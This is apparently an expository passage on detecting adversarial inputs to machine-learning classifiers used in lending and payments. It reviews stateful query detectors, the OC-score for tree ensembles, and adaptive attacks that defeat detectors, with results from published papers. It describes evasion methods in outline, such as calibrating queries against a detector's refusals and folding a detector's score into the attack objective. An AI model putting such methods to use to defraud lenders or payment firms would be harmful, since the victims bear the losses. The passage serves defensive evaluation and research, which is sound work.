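The number of accounts needed to beat the 2019 detector soon fell. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attacked it with newer methods that need fewer queries. They succeeded at least 98% of the time, using an average of 2 to 21 accounts. In the attacks that needed only two or three accounts, any wrong label counted as a success. Attacks that had to produce a specific wrong label needed no more than 21 on average.

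They also tested Blacklight, a detector from 2022 that compares each query with those from all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help an attacker. It refuses a query that is too similar to an earlier one but doesn't ban the customer. Six standard attacks failed completely against it on three sets of images. Query blinding helped the attacks only a little. One succeeded in 14% to 33% of cases, and the other five almost never did.

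Feng and colleagues got past Blacklight by using its refusals to gauge how similar queries could be before it rejected them, then making later queries just different enough to pass. With this adjustment, the success rates of the six attacks rose from zero to between 38% and 100%, and on every set of images at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. The extra queries would have cost from less than $1 to about $18.

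Making Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold increased its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues argue in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that such detectors inherently face a trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. In a preliminary test on text rather than images, Feng and colleagues used the same approach to fool a classifier protected by Blacklight in 78% of cases, though they had to alter 20% of the words on average.

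### Graphs and the timing of outputs

Later detectors analyze the whole series of queries. An attacker can keep each query just far enough from its nearest neighbor to avoid detection, but the group will still be more closely related than ordinary users' queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents queries as points in a graph and links each new one to the most similar earlier ones. An attack tends to produce a cluster of queries around one image, then a step to a new image with another cluster around it, a structure that unrelated queries don't form.

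Their system first uses simple statistics to rule out most harmless queries, then uses a neural network to examine the shape of the remaining graphs. It reduced the success rate of Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against another detector, PIHA, with a reported false positive rate of 0.04%. These results are strong, but other researchers had designed both adaptive attacks in the test, query blinding and the 2023 method, against earlier detectors. An attacker who knew about the graph might try to break up its structure.

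*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) also uses changes in the model's outputs over time. Its motivating example is a security camera, which produces many nearly identical pictures in normal use. The classifier's confidence may vary between pictures, but those variations should be unrelated to each other. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the confidence tends to drift in one direction.

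The detector first collects groups of similar queries, using a loose definition of similarity with some randomness to make it harder to learn. It then applies the Ljung–Box test to the model's confidence in the label it gave the first query of the group. The standard form of the test statistic is

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{j=1}^{h}\frac{r_j^2}{n-j},$$

where $n$ is the number of queries, $r_j$ is the correlation between outputs that are $j$ queries apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. A high $Q$ would be unlikely if the outputs were unrelated. Lee and colleagues raise an alarm when the probability of so high a value is below 2.5%, and they require at least 15 queries.

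They tested the method on four kinds of sequences, with 100 sequences of each kind and 50 images in each sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, retuned | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one image | 76 | 0 | 0 |
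| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Retuning Blacklight to ignore the harmless repetition made it miss most of the attacks, while the new detector separated all the attacks from the harmless sequences. It raised no false alarms in 300 harmless sequences, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. Lee and colleagues also report a "false positive rate" of at most 0.06 for mixed streams of queries, but they define it there as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so it isn't comparable with the other rates.

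The evidence that the detector works against adaptive attackers is weaker. Lee and colleagues tested two versions of the 2023 attack against the similarity stage alone, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. However, the same two attacks also failed completely against Blacklight on a set of smaller images, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% with them. The attacks may therefore have been less effective in the newer experiment. Lee and colleagues also did not try to disguise the time pattern.

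Attacks have also continued to improve. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack that Blacklight never detected. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses shared by several detectors whose designers had claimed 100% robustness. Randomly cropping and resizing the images gave only partial protection, reducing the success of attacks by up to 26.5%.

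### From images to payments

To detect card testing, a payment company has to group payments by merchant, device or internet address, or compare all of them, as Blacklight does with images. Comparing each account with its own past, as the 2019 detector does, isn't enough. A card tester uses a new card for every attempt, so each card's history would often contain only one suspicious payment. Large payment companies have an advantage because they process payments for many merchants. Sands says that 92% of the cards that are new to a merchant have already appeared elsewhere on Stripe's network.

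Queries are also much more expensive for some attackers. Image services typically charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries in 2023, but a fraudster probing a payment model may use up a stolen card with each trial. One of the attacks on the 2019 detector needed 1,063 queries on average, so at one card per trial, the fraudster would use up more than a thousand cards to find a single payment that passes. Long searches are therefore much less likely in payments, but the expense doesn't protect against card testing. Card testers have to try every card on their list anyway, and those who guess numbers don't need stolen cards.

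Card testers probably lose less by disguising their requests than people attacking image classifiers do. Query blinding often failed on images because altering an image also alters the classifier's answer. A card tester wants to know whether a card is active, which doesn't depend on the device or the shop. Varying these details may cost money, but it shouldn't make the answer much less useful.

Legitimate payments also repeat much more than the images in most of these experiments. A subscription service may charge 10,000 customers the same $9.99 within an hour, and a flash sale can bring in thousands of new cards buying one product. A detector that relied on similarity alone would flag both before it flagged 200 card tests. Chen and colleagues set their 0.1% false positive rate with unrelated photographs, so it gives little indication of how often this would happen.

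Stripe tries to limit the harm by tightening its defenses only where an attack seems to be under way. Sands describes a system that looks for rising risk scores in one part of a merchant's traffic, such as payments from a particular region, and then blocks payments in that part at a lower score than usual. In doubtful cases, the company can ask customers to confirm their identity with their bank instead of refusing the payment, so an honest customer who is checked by mistake can usually still complete the purchase. According to Sands, these selective checks reduced fraud by an average of 30% among US users of Stripe's checkout page.

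The time pattern that Lee and colleagues use would probably not reveal card testing, because the pattern depends on the attacker choosing each query in response to earlier answers, as the loan officers did. Someone working through a list of cards tries the next one whatever happened to the last. A sudden rise in declined payments is a more likely sign, since many stolen or guessed numbers don't work, while most subscribers' cards do. But Shopify, which provides software for online stores and has its own card-testing detector, points out that this rise takes time to appear, and by then the tester already knows which of the earlier cards are active.

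## Detecting crafted inputs to tree ensembles

Comparing successive requests doesn't help when an attacker searches on a surrogate model and submits only the finished application. The lender then has a single record to judge, and every value in it may be allowed and ordinary. Researchers at KU Leuven developed a detector that instead examines the paths an input takes through a tree ensemble and flags combinations of paths that are rare among correctly classified inputs.

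Tree ensembles are common enough in finance to justify a detector of their own. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, attribute this popularity to how easily these ensembles model tabular data. The two main types are random forests, which average many separately trained trees, and gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. XGBoost is a popular program for training gradient-boosted trees.

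### How easily small changes fool these models

A tree tests conditions such as whether income is below 40,000 euros, so its output can jump at 40,000 but stays flat on either side. An ensemble of 100 trees may have hundreds of such jumps, and some of them make no sense. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a "glitch" as a tiny range of values in which a model's output jumps and then reverts. In the paper's example, a university admissions model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues found glitches in almost every published model they examined.

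In lending, a glitch could lead the model to approve an applicant at one income but refuse the same applicant at slightly higher or lower incomes. A lender can rule out glitches in income by requiring that a higher income never worsens the score. This constraint doesn't stop an applicant from overstating income enough to cross the ordinary cut-off.

Recent experiments give conflicting results on how vulnerable tree ensembles are, including two from computer security rather than credit. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found XGBoost highly susceptible to attacks that try random changes to an input and observe the model's score. Retraining the model on crafted examples helped, but its accuracy still fell to 32% under moderate changes and 7% under the largest ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), by contrast, a random forest and an XGBoost model still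 recognized more than 99% of altered network attacks, even when the changes were large. An exact calculation confirmed that this result was not due to the search overlooking successful changes.

The second experiment limited how the attacker could alter the traffic, which may explain much of the difference. If so, a lender can make its model harder to fool by verifying the fields an attacker would most like to change.

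### The OC-score

Each path through a tree ends at a leaf, which holds the value the tree adds to the total. An input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree. The ordered list of these leaves is the input's output configuration, which completely determines the model's decision.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, reasoned that crafted inputs should have unusual configurations. Even a small ensemble has far more possible configurations than there are training examples, so most configurations never appear in training. For example, with about 20,600 California housing records and eight features, an XGBoost model with six trees had 62,248 possible configurations, and one with eight trees had 385,214.

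A good customer's application tends to reach leaves that favor approval in most trees. An attacker who changes a few values in a bad application may move it to favorable leaves in just enough trees to get it approved. The altered application then reaches a combination of leaves that good customers' applications seldom reach.

The detector keeps a reference set of training examples that the model classified correctly. When the model assigns a new input $x$ to a class $\hat{y}$, such as "approve," the detector compares the input's leaves with those of each reference example in that class. It counts the trees in which the leaves differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. The smallest count is the OC-score:

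$$\text{OC-score}(x) = \min_{x' \in R_{\hat{y}}} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[l_m(x) \ne l_m(x')\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of trees, $l_m(x)$ is the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $m$, and $R_{\hat{y}}$ contains the reference examples of class $\hat{y}$. Each term in the sum is 1 if the two leaves differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose a lender's model has five trees and approves any application whose leaf values add up to more than zero. A bad application reaches leaves 4, 1, 3, 2 and 4, which are worth −0.3, −0.5, −0.2, −0.6 and −0.4. The total is −2.0, so the model refuses it. The applicant alters two fields, which moves the application to leaf 3 in the second tree, worth +0.8, and leaf 4 in the fourth, worth +0.7. The total rises to +0.6 and the model approves it. The table compares the crafted application with three that the lender was right to approve.

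| Application | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Tree 5 | Differences from crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Approved A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Approved B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Approved C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The crafted application has an OC-score of 3. An honest new applicant who reaches leaves 1, 3, 2, 4 and 3 differs from application A only in the last tree, so they score 1. If the lender flags scores above 2, it stops the crafted application and passes the honest one.

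The comparison has to stay within the predicted class. The crafted application differs from the refused original in only two trees, so if the reference set for approvals also contained refused applications like the original, the score would drop to 2 and the crafted application would pass.

*Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023), the conference version of the work, proves that inputs with improbable configurations have higher OC-scores on average than other inputs. The proof requires that no two splits in the ensemble are identical and that few reference examples lie near the improbable configurations. It does not establish that crafted inputs have improbable configurations, an assumption that only experiments can support.

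In one such experiment, in the 2022 version, Devos and colleagues changed ordinary inputs in two ways, once to fool the model and once at random. Both altered the same number of features, and the largest change was the same size. The changes that fooled the model moved the inputs to different leaves in many more trees than the random changes did. The difference was smaller for data with few features, so the detector may be less useful for a lender whose model uses only a few.

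### Measured performance

The 2022 experiment used eight public data sets and three kinds of ensemble: XGBoost, random forests, and GROOT, a type of random forest designed to resist small changes to its inputs. For each trained model, the researchers crafted three sets of 500 inputs. The first set used the smallest change that altered the model's decision. The other two allowed changes of up to two and five times the median of those smallest changes. The researchers mixed each set with 2,500 normal inputs, or with about 1,000 for the two smallest data sets.

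They compared the OC-score with two outlier detectors, the isolation forest and the local outlier factor (LOF), and with two other methods. Model uncertainty flags inputs with a predicted probability near 50%. ML-LOO, first developed for neural networks, sets each feature to zero in turn and records how much the predicted probability changes. It flags inputs for which these changes vary widely across features.

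The OC-score did best overall, and its ROC AUC stayed fairly stable as the changes grew. The two outlier detectors did poorly in most settings. The exceptions were mainly the largest changes on three data sets with relatively few features. Uncertainty worked well for the smallest changes, but usually less well for larger ones.

For the 2023 version, the researchers replaced two of the data sets and used four attack methods. They tested on 500 crafted inputs from each method and 2,000 normal ones. Two of the methods look for the smallest change that causes a wrong answer, so the model's confidence in that answer is usually low. The other two tend to produce wrong answers with high confidence. The table shows the ROC AUC for both kinds of attack, averaged over the data sets.

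| Detector | XGBoost, unsure | XGBoost, confident | Random forest, unsure | Random forest, confident | GROOT, unsure | GROOT, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Uncertainty | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| LOF | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| ML-LOO | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

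For all three kinds of ensemble, the model's uncertainty alone detected attacks that left the model unsure better than the OC-score did, and it takes almost no computation. The OC-score has the advantage of also working against attacks that leave the model confident.

### Why the other detectors fail

The outlier detectors fail mainly because the changes are small. With each feature scaled from 0 to 1, the median change needed to fool XGBoost in the 2022 experiment was between 0.0014 and 0.032, depending on the data set. For incomes ranging from 0 to 200,000 euros, that would be a change of 280 to 6,400 euros. A record altered this little stays among the unaltered records, where both detectors give low scores.

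Fooling GROOT models required much larger changes, with medians between 0.018 and 0.5. These changes made some of the crafted inputs stand out from the normal data, and LOF reached 0.90 against confident attacks on GROOT in the 2023 tests. Ordinary anomaly detection is therefore more useful when the model is harder to fool.

Uncertainty-based detection fails when the attacker goes well past the point at which the decision changes. In the 2022 results for one data set with five features, the model's average confidence was about 99.2% on normal inputs, 66% on inputs with the smallest successful changes, and 99.6% on those with the largest. For the largest changes, a detector that flags low confidence therefore ranks normal inputs as more suspicious than crafted ones, and its ROC AUC drops below 0.5.

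In lending, low confidence roughly means a score near the cut-off. An uncertainty check might catch the edits made by loan officers at the European bank, who stopped editing once a rating reached 11. It would miss an applicant whose invented figures all favor approval, and would also flag honest borderline applicants.

ML-LOO's results varied widely between data sets. It did well on images of handwritten digits, with ROC AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93. On another data set, with a GROOT model, it scored 0.04, which means it almost always ranked normal inputs as more suspicious than adversarial ones. Reversing the ranking would have made it an excellent detector there but a terrible one for the digits, and a company without examples of attacks wouldn't know which ranking to use. One possible reason for the difference is that zero means a blank pixel in an image of a digit but the lowest value on record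 in a table, so setting an applicant's income to zero describes a very different person.

### From public data sets to loan applications

None of the data sets in either version concerns credit or fraud; they cover subjects such as house prices, particle physics, forest types, handwritten digits and web spam. The attacks could also alter any feature, whereas a borrower can misstate an income but can't edit the credit bureau's records. An attacker who can change fewer fields may have to change each one more, which could make the crafted inputs easier to detect than those in the experiments. But the attacker might also be limited to fields that affect only a few trees.

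Crafted inputs were also much more common in the tests than a lender should expect. They made up 17% to 35% of each test set in the 2022 version and half of it in 2023. In a supplement to the 2022 version, the researchers lowered the share to 9%, and the ROC AUC stayed about the same. But the share of alarms that are correct falls as crafted inputs become rarer, even when the ROC AUC doesn't change.

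For XGBoost, the OC-score's average ROC AUC in 2023 was about 0.96. If the scores of crafted and normal inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm threshold with a 1% false positive rate would catch about 56% of crafted inputs. In a test set that is half crafted, 98% of the alarms would be right, compared with only about 10% at the hypothetical payment company where 0.2% of payments are crafted.

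Devos and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm threshold may be hard to set. A lender could score verified applications that it had not used for training, then choose a threshold that only 1% exceed. Training examples in the reference set would not work, because each one matches itself and scores 0. This procedure sets the false positive rate but does not measure the detection rate, and the lender would have to repeat it whenever its model or customers changed. The score is a whole number, so a small ensemble also has few possible thresholds.

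The OC-score could also wrongly flag honest applicants who are unusual. For example, a recent immigrant with a high salary and no credit history may reach a combination of leaves that few approved customers share. Checks for synthetic identities may wrongly flag some of the same people.

The 2023 version does not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. Three of its four attack methods have full access to the ensemble, and the fourth uses only the ensemble's predictions, but none of them tries to keep the OC-score low. The high numbers therefore measure how well the score detects attacks designed to fool only the model.

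### Later tests and faster versions

Other researchers have since obtained much more mixed results with the OC-score. In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2024) tested it on four sets of network and vehicle data, using it to protect models that distinguish network attacks from harmless traffic. Half of the test inputs were crafted to fool these models, and the researchers tuned the alarm threshold for each data set.

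With the OC-score, the systems made the right decision for 97% and 98% of inputs on two of the data sets, but for only 50% and 56% on the other two. The undefended models were almost always right about ordinary inputs, so they would have scored about 50% without a detector. The reported false positive rates on the two data sets with poor results were 67% and 26%. These rates seem to count harmless traffic that the whole system labeled as an attack, so they aren't directly comparable with the false positive rate of a detector on its own.

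The best alarm thresholds ranged from 1 to 13 across the four data sets, although the models had only 25 or 50 trees. A lender therefore can't copy a threshold that worked for someone else.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani propose a different detector, Iceman. Before the model goes into use, Iceman maps regions of possible inputs in which a small change can produce a wrong decision. It then flags inputs that fall in or near those regions. The protected systems were right at least 98% of the time on all four data sets, and Iceman was 5 to 115 times faster than the OC-score. But the researchers used the same program to build the regions and to generate test attacks, which may have favored Iceman. In lending, the regions would probably include many honest applicants close to the cut-off.

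In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested the OC-score again, on two sets of vehicle data, and it made almost no errors on either. They had measured an accuracy of 56% on one of these data sets the year before. The new model had 254 trees instead of 25, and they generated the attacks on a surrogate model. More trees give the score a finer scale, which may explain some of the improvement. It can't explain all of it, because one of the good results in 2024 came from a model with only 25 trees.

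They mainly wanted a faster method. In their tests, the OC-score took 6 to 32 milliseconds per input because it compares each new configuration with the whole reference set. Their replacement, Maverick, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce typical configurations and makes larger errors on unusual ones. It was 85 to 563 times faster and nearly as accurate. The difference hardly matters for a loan application, but a payment company may have only tens of milliseconds to decide. A smaller reference set may also be enough. On one large data set, Devos and colleagues cut the time by 97% by using only 10% of the examples, with barely any loss of accuracy.

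Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani also warn that an attacker could corrupt the reference set. In lending, this could happen without deliberate effort. If a borrower with a crafted application repays the loan, the lender will record the approval as correct and may add the application to the reference set when it retrains the model. Later applications with the same pattern would then have OC-scores close to zero.

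### Features that attacks change repeatedly

Attacks on a tree ensemble also tend to change the same few features. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, generated 10,000 crafted inputs for each of two data sets, one of handwritten digits and one of web spam. Fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the attacks. The researchers suggest that some parts of an ensemble are especially sensitive to small changes, so attacks on different inputs exploit the same parts.

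In one study, researchers tested tree ensembles on ten data sets with between 33 and 784 features. For each model, they identified the features that attacks changed most often and allowed further attacks to change only those. These made up 17% of the features on average. When a successful attack existed, the restricted search found one about 90% of the time.

Cascioli and colleagues wanted to generate attacks faster, which helps developers test their models. They did not build a detector, and a lender could not easily turn their finding into an alarm for individual applications. The lender sees only the submitted values, not the truthful ones, so it doesn't know which fields the applicant changed. It can compare versions only if it has logged earlier attempts or the customer has applied before, and even then some changes would be honest corrections.

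The finding is more useful for deciding what to verify. A lender could attack its own model, list the self-reported fields that the successful attacks change most, and ask for documents supporting those first. At the European bank, the recorded liabilities would have been an obvious candidate.

The benefit depends on how many attacks still succeed when the applicant can't change the verified fields. The 90% figure doesn't measure this, because it comes from attacks that could change only the recurring features. Attackers might switch to other features that work almost as well. The list may also change when the lender retrains its model. The pattern may be less useful for simple credit models, since the researchers found no consistent gain in speed on data with fewer than 25 features or with only categorical features.

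Naik and colleagues' program, XCount, offers a way to examine the remaining risk before a model is deployed. The thresholds in an ensemble's trees divide all possible inputs into regions, and every input in a region gets the same output. XCount estimates the number of regions from which changing a chosen group of features can shift the output by more than a set amount. They developed it partly to check whether features such as race or gender can change a decision, but a lender could use it to check the fields it doesn't verify.

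If the count fell sharply once the lender verified income, for example, that would be a good reason to pay for verification. But XCount gives every region the same weight, whether it contains thousands of likely applicants or none, so the lender would also need to find out how many of its real applicants fall in the sensitive regions.

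## What happens to detectors when the attacker knows them

Devos and colleagues tested the OC-score against attacks that tried to fool the model and ignored the detector. In image classification, detectors have failed many times when the attacker took them into account. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took ten detectors of crafted images from seven recent papers and got past all of them.

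### Ten detectors and what they measured

Carlini and Wagner used two standard collections of small images: MNIST, which has 70,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 color photos of ten kinds of object. The detectors fall into four groups:

- Three rely on a neural network that has learned to tell crafted images from genuine ones.
- Three use principal components, which are the patterns that explain most of the variation among images.
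- Two compare the statistical distribution of crafted images with that of genuine ones.
- Two blur the image or randomly switch off parts of the classifier, then check whether the answer changes.

The attack searched for the smallest change that would make the classifier give a particular wrong answer. The unaware attacker targeted only the classifier, while the informed attacker knew every detail of the detector. The percentages in the last column of the table show how much more the informed attacker had to change an image, on average, than with no detector.

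| What the detector used | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "crafted" class in the classifier | 98.5% caught (digits) | Evaded, 10% more change (digits) |
| Second network that sees the image | 98% caught (digits) | Evaded, 13% more change (digits) |
| Second network that sees the classifier's inner layers | 81% caught, 28% false positives (photos) | Evaded, 34% more change (photos) |
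| Minor components of the image | Worked on digits, not photos | Evaded |
| Main components only | No test | Easier to fool than a standard undefended network (digits) |
| Components of the inner layers | 62% caught, 37% false positives (digits) | No special attack needed |
| Distribution of a whole set of images | Missed | No special attack needed |
| Density of similar genuine images | Worked on digits, not photos | Evaded, 86% more change (digits) |
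| Randomly switching off parts of the classifier | 75% caught (digits), 95% (photos) | Evaded 98% of the time, 80% more change (digits) |
| Blurring | 80% of attacks undone (digits) | Evaded, no more change |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker didn't know about them. One reason is that the original tests often used weak attacks. For example, the detector that examines inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, and it wrongly flagged 28% of genuine images.

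Some detectors also relied on a quirk of the data. In MNIST, the edge pixels of genuine images are almost always exactly zero, while attacks tend to leave faint marks there. The detector based on minor components detected these marks. It found no difference between genuine and attacked photos, which have no blank border, and an attacker could evade it on MNIST by leaving the border unchanged.

The density detector checks whether an input's values in the classifier's last hidden layer are similar to those of many genuine images of the same class. On photos, it scored the adversarial version as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

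### One more constraint for the attacker

Carlini and Wagner's informed attacks add the detector's score to the quantity that the attacker is already trying to minimize. For an original image $x$ and a crafted image $x'$, this can be written as

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c\,\left[\ell_{\text{model}}(x') + \ell_{\text{detector}}(x')\right].$$

The first term keeps the change small. The other two are penalties weighted by $c$. One shrinks as the image gets closer to fooling the model and the other as it gets closer to passing the detector, so the attacker treats the detector as one more constraint in the search. For the density detector, the penalty reached zero once the crafted image looked at least as typical as the median training image.

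A lender pays out only on applications that the model approves and the detector passes. This set can't be empty, because it includes applications from honest, creditworthy people.

The model initially rejects a bad application. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector changes the application just enough for the model to approve it, and the detector may flag the result. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for the smallest change that gets the application past both. Against this attacker, the detector helps only by requiring a larger change, or by ruling out every change the attacker is able to make.

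An attacker can also succeed without full knowledge of the model. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, gave one half to the attacker and used the other to build the defended classifier with the extra "crafted" class. The attacker built a surrogate model with the same defense and used it to find adversarial images, which fooled the real system 98% of the time. These images needed more than twice as much change as those made with full knowledge, but only 4% more than a surrogate-based attack needed on an undefended classifier.

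### The odds test

In 2019, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed a detector called the odds test. It adds random noise to an image many times and records how the classifier's score for each class changes. A genuine image's scores barely change, while those of a crafted image tend to shift back toward the true class. They reported a detection rate of 99% at a false positive rate of 1%.

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) defeated the test with mimicry. They calculated the average scores of genuine images in each class, with and without noise, and crafted images with similar scores. They then trained a new detector on these images and attacked it too. Finally, they repeated this cycle 25 times. The table shows detection rates on CIFAR-10 photos at a false positive rate of 5%.

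| Detector | Earlier attack | Attack aimed at this detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original odds test | 99.9% | 2.2% |
| Detector retrained on mimicry | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Detector retrained 25 times | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Each round of retraining seemed to work until the attacker responded. The detector caught 1.7% of attacks and flagged 5% of genuine images, so flagging images at random at the same 5% rate would have caught more attacks.

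Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, independently broke the same odds test and explained why it had looked so strong. Standard attacks produce images that either barely cross the model's decision boundary or receive unusually high confidence. The test detects both, but an attacker can avoid both. When Tramèr and colleagues aimed for the confidence of an ordinary image, the test caught none of their attacks.

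### Rules for a fair test

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defense tested it against an adaptive attacker. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen such defenses, some of them detectors, and found ways around all of them. The original tests often reused an attack designed for an earlier defense or gave the attacker a poorly chosen goal.

One of the thirteen defenses had a separate detector for each of ten classes. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes, although an attacker only needs to fool the one for the class that the model predicts. When the attack was corrected to target only that detector, the share of images that the system handled safely fell from 30% to 11%. For a second version of the defense, the share fell from 55% to 37%, so a broken defense can still handle some images safely.

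The two papers' advice amounts to a set of rules for testing a detector:

- Use the strongest attacks available, since weak ones flatter the detector.
- Attack the model and the detector together, and assume the attacker knows how both work.
- Design a new attack for each detector. Resistance to older attacks is only a basic check.
- Keep the attack simple, and make sure that a better value of its objective really brings it closer to success.
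- Report the detection rate together with the false positive rate, preferably at a false positive rate of 1%.
- Test on more than one kind of data, and publish the code. The designers of seven of the ten detectors from 2017 had not.

A single failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust. The randomized classifier detected 60% of the images crafted in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They then found that their objective was a poor fit for their search method, and an attack with a different objective succeeded 98% of the time.

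The adaptive test that Lee and colleagues ran on their stateful detector was only a basic check under these rules because it reused an older attack.

### Detectors tested in 2026

Some recent papers follow the rules more closely. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four standard detectors, each against an attack aimed at its own score. On three image datasets, the detectors caught 0% to 2.4% of crafted images at a 5% false positive rate.

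Their own detector, a "verifier," did much better. The researchers start with a copy of the classifier and train it to recover the true label of images crafted to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's answer a low score. The verifier caught 39% to 47% of crafted images at about the same false positive rate, even when the attacker targeted it directly. Without training on these adaptive attacks, it missed almost all of them.

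Repeated retraining had achieved only 2.9% against the odds test's successor, also on CIFAR-10 and with the same limit on changes. One likely reason is that the earlier detector received only 20 numbers, the classifier's ten scores with and without noise, while the verifier receives the whole image. The verifier was also trained on far more images.

The verifier's gains depended on the kind of attack. It did equally well against two new search methods with the same limit on changes to any single pixel. But when the attack limited the total change to the image, the detection rate fell to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on a set of house numbers. On a third set it rose to 62%. The images in that set are larger, so the same limit on total change may have been stricter there. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of training on crafted examples,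 whose protection has held up against adaptive attacks but does not carry over to other kinds of change.

If a detector at the hypothetical payment company had a 40% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, only about 1.6% of its alarms would be correct.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, tests a detector that measures how strongly an image matches 70 general descriptions. Against three attacks that did not account for the detector, its ROC AUC averaged about 0.99 on both CIFAR-10 and another set of photos. When the attacks did account for it, the averages were 0.79 and 0.84. The two experiments were not set up identically, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain all of the difference. The final tests in *GraphRectify* (2026), by the same researchers, also use attacks that target the detector.

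### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Detecting crafted inputs and classifying them correctly are closely linked tasks, although people often assume that detection is easier. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if a system with a detector is robust to changes of size $\epsilon$, it can be turned into a classifier that needs no detector and is robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$.

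Here, a system is robust on an input if it classifies the unaltered input correctly without flagging it, and either correctly classifies or flags every altered version within distance $\epsilon$.

Suppose a lender has a system that is robust to income misstatements of up to 4,000 euros. The following procedure makes the right decision whenever the stated income is within 2,000 euros of the truth:

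1. Run the system on the application. If it raises no flag, accept its decision, which must be correct.
2. If it does raise a flag, try every income within 2,000 euros of the stated one until the system raises no flag. This search must succeed, because the true income is in that range and the system doesn't flag truthful applications.
3. Accept the decision for the income found. It is at most 2,000 euros from the stated income, which is at most 2,000 from the truth. The total is within 4,000 euros, so the decision must be correct.

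By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The search is quick with one field but impossibly slow with thousands of pixels and a neural network, so the proof doesn't provide a practical classifier. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at half the distance yields a slow detector that is robust at the full distance.

Tramèr used the result to check the published claims for 14 detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. One detector's results, for example, implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks that reduced the best known classifier's accuracy to 30%. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and the more likely explanation was that their tests had used weak attacks.

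The proof leaves open the possibility of robust detectors. One of the twelve claims could have been a breakthrough. Slow methods might also make classifiers more robust, although the evidence so far suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power. The result concerns the worst change an attacker could make, so a detector may still be useful against attackers who can't find that change.

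Passing the check doesn't prove that a detector works. The odds test was one of the two detectors whose claims looked plausible, and it failed completely. The 2026 verifier passes easily because its results on CIFAR-10 imply a slow classifier with an accuracy of about 30% at half the distance, where a practical classifier had already reached 79%.

### What changes in credit and payments

Tramèr's proof works for any distance metric, including the number of fields changed, so it also covers loan applications. But lenders face a more basic limit, because an applicant who earns 30,000 euros and states 32,000 may submit the same form as an honest applicant who earns 32,000. If the lender should refuse one and accept the other, no detector that uses only the form can classify both correctly. This is less of a problem with images, because a slightly altered photo of a truck is not a genuine photo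 of a dog.

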